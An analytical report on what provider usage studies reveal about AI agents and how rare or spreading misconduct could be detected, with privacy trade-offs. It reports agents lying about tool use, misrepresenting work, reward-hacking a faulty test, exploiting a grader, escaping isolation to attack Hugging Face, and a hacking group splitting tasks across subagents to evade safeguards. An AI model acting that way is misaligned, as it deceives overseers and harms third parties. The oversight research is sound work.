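The largest studies of agents in use come from agent providers, because they hold the logs. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. It combines a broad sample of individual API tool calls with whole Claude Code sessions.

### Tool calls through the API

Anthropic had Claude classify each of the 998,481 API tool calls in the sample. Nearly half came from software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions. A person appeared to be involved in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

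Only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible actions, but such actions may be much more common per session. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected averaged 101 tool calls. If API sessions were equally long, they would average about 0.8 irreversible actions each, although a few deployments that send a lot of email could account for most of those actions.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When staff checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels saying no person was involved in a call were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when it didn't. For example, an agent that moderates comments reads text that people wrote, but those people aren't directing it. If one in five positive labels were wrong, the true share of calls involving a person would be 58% instead of 73%. However, the bound applies only to people who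 appear in the context of a call. A customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic can't observe, so the share of actions that somebody eventually checks could be higher than 73%.

Humans were also less often involved in harder tasks. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

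Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). The table gives the average risk and autonomy scores of some of the clusters:

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Implement API key exfiltration backdoors disguised as legitimate development features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Relocate metallic sodium and reactive chemical containers in laboratory settings | 4.8 | 2.9 |
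| Retrieve and display patient medical records for requesting users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy bug fixes and patches to production web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Red team privilege escalation and credential theft disguised as legitimate development | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Autonomously execute cryptocurrency trades for profit generation | 2.2 | 7.7 |

The first cluster describes agents building hidden ways to steal keys, but many of these calls were probably tests. Developers often evaluate an agent by giving it a staged job in an invented company. A good test is hard to distinguish from real work, and Claude's classifications don't separate the two. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts are evaluations, and it can't tell whether any cryptocurrency trades were executed. It doesn't estimate what share of each cluster is tests, so readers can't work out how many thefts, if any, were real.

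### How people supervise Claude Code

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median barely changed. The increase was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, turn length should have jumped at each release. Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more independence than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

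That conclusion is plausible, but turn lengths are weak evidence for it. People switch to new models gradually, which would smooth out any jump. The figure also fell somewhat after mid-January, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so a change in who uses the product may have affected it. Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, that estimate measures a person's working time, not how long the agent runs, so it can't be compared directly with turn lengths.

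Results from Anthropic's staff are more persuasive. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users work for the company that makes the model, and a model classified which tasks succeeded.

Users with more experience approve fewer individual actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to people watching for problems instead of checking every action in advance.

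The heaviest users may have worked differently from the start, though. The approval data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show whether they changed.

To find out why work stops, Anthropic had Claude read about 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and then clustered the reasons. Staff combined some similar clusters by hand. The most common were:

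| Why Claude stopped | Why people interrupted |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches (35%) | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked (32%) |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To ask for missing credentials or access (12%) | They wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) |
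| To get approval before acting (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This is some of the best published evidence about an agent's own conduct, but it doesn't show that Claude stops to ask at the right moments, since a pointless question counts the same as one that prevents a deletion. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may account for some of the stops.

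### Who decides, and which sessions succeed

The June 2026 study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic found that people made, on average, about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the payroll repair, the order to deploy would be a planning decision by the developer, and storing sort codes as text would be an execution decision by the agent. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

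These shares give every decision equal weight, regardless of its consequences. A user who chooses nine minor features but lets the agent decide whether to change a live database would appear to be firmly in control.

The mix of work changed quickly. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose 27%. It treats these prices as a way to compare tasks rather than as real dollar values. Because the number of users was growing fast, the trends don't show whether the same people began using the agent differently.

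Sessions went better when the user appeared to understand the subject:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user occupation. Most of the improvement is between novice and intermediate, so working knowledge of the subject seems nearly as useful as mastery. The large gap between verified and partial success also shows how much the rates depend on the measure of success. Many sessions that helped the user probably left no passing test, matching commit or thanks in the log.

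Experts also appeared to get far more work out of each prompt, with about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. Much of this gap seems to reflect other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, compared with raw ratios of 2.4 and 5.3.

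A background in software made less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, possibly because managing people is good practice for directing an agent. Another possible reason is that managers more often tell Claude when they have what they wanted, since explicit confirmation counts as evidence of success.

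### Office work and scientific research

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The sessions took place from 11 to 31 May 2026 and came from more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted them by type of work. About half of use was business operations or text-based work, such as generating reports, building checklists and preparing presentations. Software development made up only a small share, because developers tend to use Claude Code.

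Software therefore accounts for about half of agent activity or very little of it, depending on the Anthropic product studied. The Cowork sample also averages fewer than two sessions per organisation, which makes it hard for one company to dominate the results but also means the sample can show little about how any organisation's use changes over time.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applies similar methods to research, using a sample of 207,049 sessions on consumer plans from 2 August to 30 September 2026. Of these, 128,914 came from Claude's chat and Cowork products and 78,135 from Claude Code, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Anthropic compared the share of sessions spent on each task with its estimate of how researchers divide their working time. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use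 Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Task | Researchers' time | Chat and Cowork sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Scientists used Claude most for tasks that AI already does well. Tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's capability ratings had about twice as large a share of chat and Cowork sessions as of researchers' time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. But the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as most important for research results, followed by data gathering.

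Anthropic suggests several reasons for the mismatch. Data gathering often involves physical work. Some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves or think current AI isn't good at developing them. Ideas may also come up during sessions that the classifier labels as something else, since it assigns each session only one task. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product for researchers, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions. The survey and the sessions also represent different people, since most respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences.

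Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but produced 32.7% of the Claude Code research sessions, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (IT之家, 2026). Because the second figure is a share of sessions, a small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

Unpublished research is unusually sensitive, so the study limited what it collected. IT之家 reports that the system kept only labels for the field, subfield and task, and did not extract or store data, hypotheses, methods, early findings or unpublished papers. These labels protect a laboratory's ideas far better than free-text summaries would, but they can't be used to check whether Claude's analysis was correct.

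In *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, the research institute Ai2 instead introduces a public collection of more than 250,000 queries to its science tools, with the full text and records of what users clicked. Outsiders can therefore check Ai2's categories against the queries.

Usage logs also exclude people who don't use the product. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Twice as many researchers with typically male names used coding agents as those with typically female names.

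### Codex

OpenAI's main study of agent use, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), used classifiers with fixed categories rather than clustering. It compared people with personal Codex accounts, people with organisational accounts and OpenAI's own workers. A classifier assigned each request to a task category according to the outcome the user wanted. To compare the groups, the researchers calculated each user's mix of tasks and then averaged across users, so a person who made thousands of requests counted no more than one who made ten.

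Codex's share of use depends heavily on whether each person or each token is counted equally. Among engineers with organisational accounts, the average person got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT. But Codex produced 88.3% of the group's output tokens, because the people who used it generated far more text.

Software tasks were the most common in all three groups. OpenAI's workers also used Codex for research, recruiting, sales and other business work, although Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through organisational accounts grew 189-fold from August 2025. This probably overstates the growth, because Johnston and colleagues classified users by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Someone who tried Codex in August and soon stopped would have no classification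 and might be missing from the August count.

People also asked for larger tasks. A model used the text of each request to estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete it without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These estimates come from 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

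Part of that rise could come from people sending more requests. If 1% of requests were that large, a person who sent 10 in a month would have about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and a person who sent 30 would have a 26% chance. A request for eight hours of work isn't evidence that the agent completed it. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the study doesn't directly prove gains in productivity or software quality, and that output tokens are not the same as finished work.

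METR is trying to measure how much time Claude Code saves people by comparing how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Anthropic says preliminary results from the study, which is part of the outside-research pilot, suggest that newer models save significantly more time than older ones.

Some of Johnston and colleagues' most informative results came from timestamps, which a program can use to calculate how long agents ran and whether their turns overlapped, without a model reading the sessions. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two-thirds of individual and organisational users never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI's workers, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. The top 1% of OpenAI employees had agents running for a combined 71 hours or more in an average day. This is equivalent to roughly three or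 more agents running around the clock, which leaves little time for a person to review each action.

### Other agents and public evidence

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has also studied its agents. Johnston and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper on its browser agent, which found that early use covered productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. A 2026 paper compared Perplexity's Search product with its more autonomous Computer product on matched tasks. Computer did substantially more of the work and finished it faster. Matching tasks isolates an agent's effect better than comparing different users' ordinary sessions, because people tend to give agents different work.

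Researchers without access to private logs have used several other sources of data. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools built with MCP, the standard for connecting agents to other software. The tools show what actions agents can take, and so where risks might arise, but not how each session used them. The paper also cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, in which programming accounted for 58% of tokens. That is close to Anthropic's figure of nearly half, even though Anthropic counted API tool calls rather than tokens.

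*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimates which occupations are adopting agents from agent configurations in public GitHub repositories. Adoption was higher in better-paid occupations, but occupations requiring at least a master's degree had lower adoption than those requiring a bachelor's. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of the adoption it could detect in public repositories. A study of one provider's traffic covers only part of that activity, and people may choose different agents for different work.

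Clustering also misses checks that never appear in a provider's logs, such as a person reviewing the agent's output in another program. Asking the people who build agents can reveal these checks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) interviewed 20 deployment teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, and found that teams make agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system rather than through better algorithms.

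| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| API tool calls | Actions across thousands of customers | How actions combine |
| Claude Code sessions | Whole pieces of work | Unattended runs and other products |
| Codex requests | What people delegate | Whether the agent did it properly |
| MCP tools | Actions available to agents | What happened in each session |
| Public repositories | Adoption across companies' products | Private work |
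| Interviews and surveys | Safeguards outside the logs | Problems the builders haven't noticed |

### Users' tasks and agents' behaviour

These studies show much more about what people ask agents to do than about how the agents behave. The June study's kinds of work, Codex's task categories and the research labels all describe goals, so they can't distinguish a careful session from a reckless one with the same request.

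Risk scores reflect the harm a mistake could cause, not how much misconduct occurred. The cluster of agents retrieving patient records has a risk score of 4.4 because a mistake could hurt somebody. The score doesn't show how often an agent gave a record to the wrong person, and a cluster with a lower score could contain more mistakes.

The success rates depend on the user, the agent and the task together. A session might fail because the agent deleted the wrong file, the user gave poor instructions, or the task was impossible. The most common reason for interrupting Claude Code is similarly ambiguous, because Anthropic's category, "missing technical context or corrections", covers both information the user forgot to give and the agent's mistakes.

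The strongest evidence about behaviour covers when Claude Code pauses, how many actions it takes per turn and which decisions it makes, which are useful measures of independence. But the main findings of Anthropic's February and June studies don't include how often agents exceeded their permissions, reported false results or tried to hide a mistake.

Researchers can also use the same tools to study behaviour directly. In the outside-research pilot, the Oxford group studied how Claude acted as well as how people felt. Its early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, and its refusals or disagreement to users pushing back. The group studied Claude.ai conversations, where the relevant behaviour is mostly in the text. For an agent, a model would have to compare the user's instructions, the agent's actions and its closing report, which may be hundreds of steps apart.

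## Detecting rare or spreading behaviour across deployments

An agent that deletes a customer's live records and then reports success should be caught the first time it happens. A usage study would probably withhold that session because few others resemble it. Anthropic says in its February 2026 study that tasks performed by only a few customers "will not surface in this analysis". Tamkin and colleagues also say the method isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Better models won't remove this limit, because minimum group sizes are meant to hide small groups. The higher minimums Anthropic plans will hide more of them. Differential privacy has a similar effect, because it prevents any single session from noticeably changing the results.

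### How many sessions a rare behaviour needs

Suppose that agents silently delete live records in 1 of 100,000 sessions. A sample of 250,000 sessions, about the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, would contain an average of

$$250{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 2.5$$

such cases. The sample has a 92% chance of including at least one, but almost no chance of including enough to meet a minimum of 50. The expected number reaches 50 at 5 million sessions. Because the actual number varies, a study would need about 6.2 million sessions for a 95% chance of finding 50 cases, and they would all have to land in the same cluster. If the deletions come from a fault in two customers' products, no sample would be large enough to meet a minimum of five organisations.

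Counting deletions with a classifier avoids the clustering problem but adds false alarms. The table assumes the classifier finds every real case in the 250,000 sessions.

| Share of ordinary sessions wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 250 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 25 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 2.5 | 50% |

An error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most facets, but here it makes about 99 of every 100 flags wrong. Showing that a classifier does better is also hard. A tester would need to run it on about 300,000 ordinary sessions with no false flags to be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000. The tester would also need to know that those sessions were ordinary, which is difficult if nobody may read them.

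False positives may also share a cause. For example, the classifier might flag 200 sessions in which developers asked an agent to clear a test database. Those sessions could form a cluster large enough to release, while the two or three harmful deletions stayed hidden. Readers would see an alarming description of harmless work.

### Four ways to search

| Method | Input | Output | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
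| Filter, then cluster | Every session, or a very large sample | Descriptions of groups of flagged sessions | High, because a model screens nearly everyone and flagged groups are sensitive |
| Ask about conduct | The instructions, actions and closing reply in each session | Counts of "yes", "no" and "can't tell" | Low for counts, higher if the model explains its answers |
| Compare model versions | Labels for sessions with each version | Two rates for each behaviour | Low for labels, higher if the provider replays whole sessions |
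| Link sessions | Sessions and the tools, repositories or messages they share | Rates for agents that did and didn't see the behaviour | High, because the links show who works with whom |

Filtering sessions first can make a rare behaviour common enough among those that remain to form a cluster. Suppose a provider runs a cheap classifier on 50 million sessions. If 1 in 100,000 contains a real deletion, there are 500 real cases, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% adds about 50,000 false flags. If a stronger model then rejects 99% of the false flags and keeps all the real cases, about 1,000 sessions remain, half of them real. Clustering could then produce a group of deletions well above the minimum of 50, although the stronger model would read only about 0.1% of the sessions. This calculation is optimistic because the two models may make the same mistakes. Screening every session also gives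 up the protection of random sampling.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a Claude model that could operate a computer. It then had Claude filter for conversations that involved computer use, and clustered a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues report that safety staff used the results to refine their safeguards and act against accounts that had broken the rules. This is one of the clearest published cases of clustering helping to find misuse of an agent, although they don't describe the misuse or say how much there was.

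Clustering an unfiltered sample is still useful for checking a filter, because a filter can find only what its designers built it to find. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and had wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The same comparison could show, for example, that a detector for data theft flags ordinary backups.

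### Asking about the agent's conduct

A facet for conduct asks what the agent did with its instructions. A provider could ask three questions about every session:

- Did the agent change anything that the user hadn't asked it to change?
- If a permission or an error blocked the agent, did it find a way around the block?
- Does the closing reply match the tool results?

Each question needs "no" and "can't tell" as possible answers. The answers should also record failed attempts, because an agent that tried to delete a database but lacked permission shows the same disregard for instructions as one that succeeded.

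Some kinds of misconduct are common enough to measure in an ordinary sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a model to grade ChatGPT replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The grader flagged GPT-5.4 for lying about its use of tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 turns and for misrepresenting completed work in 259.1. If 206.8 were the true rate of lying about tools, 250,000 turns would contain about 517 cases. About two-thirds of the flags from a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would then be correct, compared with 1% for the rare deletions.

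These figures exclude Codex and API traffic, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work. The model that graded the replies could also read GPT-5.4's reasoning, which helps distinguish a lie from a mistake. The grader would have less evidence for an agent that doesn't write out its reasoning.

### Comparing model versions

Counting the same behaviour in two model versions can show whether an update made it more common. In Williams and colleagues' data, lying about tools rose from 65.0 cases per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, while misrepresenting completed work barely changed. But rates may also change because people use a new model for different tasks. For the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between consecutive models, possibly in part because OpenAI changed the instructions it gave the model during that time.

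Replaying old conversations with a new model separates the effect of the model from that of its users. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the reply to one user message and everything after it, and had the new model answer instead. They graded the new answers and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release.

Replaying past sessions with an unreleased model is harder with agents because the new model may run commands that the old one didn't. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, another model imitated the tools. It could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. A third model, asked to tell a real session from a simulated one,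 mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, this happened only 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that aggregate analysis of simulated deployments showed, before release, that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Such predictions can be badly wrong. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2.

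Rare behaviour is hard to detect with this method too. With about 700,000 samples, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least 0.00286% of turns, or about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared ten times, and at that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. A behaviour that occurred in 1 in 100,000 turns would appear about seven times and could go unnoticed. Even with a perfect classifier, an analyst would need roughly 2.3 million sessions with each model version to have an 80% chance of detecting that this rate had doubled.

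### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up misbehaviour from another agent's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code couldn't pass it. They were told to report a faulty test and forbidden to write code that recognised it and returned the expected answer.

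Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in these teams cheated, apparently because they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

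In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see six neighbours' previous code, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

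A pipeline that summarises each session separately could count the cheats but would miss this pattern. Suppose that a quarter of a company's agents have seen a cheat and that they behave as Vaid's did. The overall rate would be

$$0.25 \times 44\% + 0.75 \times 2\% = 12.5\%$$

The pipeline would report the same 12.5% if every agent had an independent one-in-eight chance of cheating. In that case, the provider would need to change the model. If the cheating is spreading, removing the cheats from the shared record might be enough.

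Rejecting a cheat doesn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A study that counted only accepted work would miss the first cheat and its influence. Warnings worked better than rejection: when honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

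The effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 always followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, so they don't show how readily other misconduct spreads.

Similar spread has occurred in larger systems. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Google DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. Summaries of their final reports would probably have shown only successes.

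Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests, which it intended to keep isolated. Some noticed one another through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. A usage study that requires a minimum number of organisations in each cluster would withhold all 1,200 sessions, because they belonged to one company.

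### Linking sessions without publishing the links

To find such patterns in customers' sessions, a pipeline has to know which sessions had access to the same material. A program could replace each repository, message or file with a fingerprint, a code that is the same whenever the content is the same. It could then check whether each agent had read something from an earlier flagged session, and sort the sessions into four groups:

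| | Agent misbehaved | Agent didn't misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Read material from a flagged session | Count A | Count B |
| Didn't read such material | Count C | Count D |

Only these counts would need to leave the pipeline. The pipeline should compare what agents read rather than look for copies in what they wrote, because agents may rewrite what they borrow. In Vaid's first experiment, every cheating agent wrote original code.

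A difference between the rows wouldn't prove the behaviour had spread. Agents in the same repository may all cheat because they face the same faulty test, even if none reads another's work. Vaid could rule this out in the team experiments by giving agents the same problems and changing only the record. With real sessions, an analyst could compare agents in one repository before and after the first cheat, although other things may have changed too.

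The published counts reveal little, but the underlying links between sessions are more sensitive than the summaries because they show which employees share a project, which companies use the same supplier and who sends messages to whom. The provider should delete the fingerprints after counting. It would also need to group API requests into sessions before counting, which Anthropic can't yet do reliably.

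### When staff should be able to open a session

Counts and cluster descriptions can show that something is wrong, but investigators often need the records to learn what happened. METR (2026) independently investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Its account describes how a typical agent found the message board and joined the attack, and quotes the reasoning of three agents. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, which suggests how much work such an investigation can require.

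Some misuse is also designed to look harmless in each record. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that divided a campaign among subagents to get past a model's safeguards. Someone has to connect the subagents' records to recognise the attack, and one campaign won't meet a minimum cluster size meant for thousands of unrelated users.

Anthropic's safety version of the pipeline, which has no minimums, also skips the final privacy audit. It covers consumer accounts and some API traffic, but excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. When a cluster looks suspicious, a few authorised staff can read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a cluster, since some of the users in it may have done nothing wrong.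 When a research study reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregate results to its safeguards team, which can lead to an investigation.

More accurate alerts protect privacy as well as safety, because staff open fewer innocent sessions. At the 0.1% false-positive rate above, staff would read about 100 innocent sessions for every real deletion, and some of those would contain information about people who had never used the product. If a second model removed 99% of the false flags, staff would read about one innocent session per real deletion.

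OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests that human review can be rare. The technology news site IT Brief UK reports that the company's monitor checked tens of millions of internal sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. That overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't reveal how many problems both the monitor and the employees missed. Customers also have more reason to object to monitoring than employees, who may expect their employer to check their work.

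Aggregate-only rules suit published research, because a researcher studying general patterns doesn't need to know which company had an accident, but they work poorly for safety, where one session may be the only warning. Restricted access to individual sessions after an alert is a reasonable exception if the provider defines the alerts in advance, logs each time staff open a session and doesn't reuse the contents for research. The main danger is that the exception grows until staff can read sessions for almost any reason.

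The provider could often ask the customer to investigate an alert first. If it showed that an agent had deleted Tarnbrook's payroll records, the provider could give Tarnbrook the session number and the type of problem. Tarnbrook's staff can already read the session, and they know whether anybody authorised the deletion. This wouldn't work if the customer were the suspected attacker.

### Pooling results across providers

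Several providers might each have too few cases of a behaviour to publish. If five providers each found 12 sessions in which agents deleted live records, none would meet a publication minimum of 50, but together they would have 60. Cryptographic methods can add up the counts without revealing any provider's count to the others, which would also ease concerns about competition.

Pooling samples from several providers doesn't make the flags more accurate. If a behaviour occurred in 1 in 100,000 sessions, five samples of 250,000 sessions each would contain about 12.5 real cases. They would also produce 1,250 false flags if each provider's classifier had a 0.1% false-positive rate. Only about 1% of the flags would be real, the same share as in a single sample. The providers would also need to define a deletion the same way and count in the same unit. A company that used three providers could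 appear as three organisations unless the providers had a private way to match customers.

Public conversations offer a simpler way to compare models from different companies. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with OpenAI models. In 63.9% of comparisons, the results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Other companies' models could answer the same conversations, but the researchers haven't tested whether the predictions would hold for those models or for agents.

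Misconduct that spreads between agents is harder to study this way, because the agents may run on different providers' models. Vaid found that all the OpenAI models tested and two open models cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. If an agent running one company's model leaves a cheat in a shared repository and an agent running another company's model copies it, each provider has only its own agent's session. Anthropic has called for industry-wide research on linking API requests without compromising privacy. To trace a cheat between models, providers or the repository's owner would also need to compare fingerprints of shared material.
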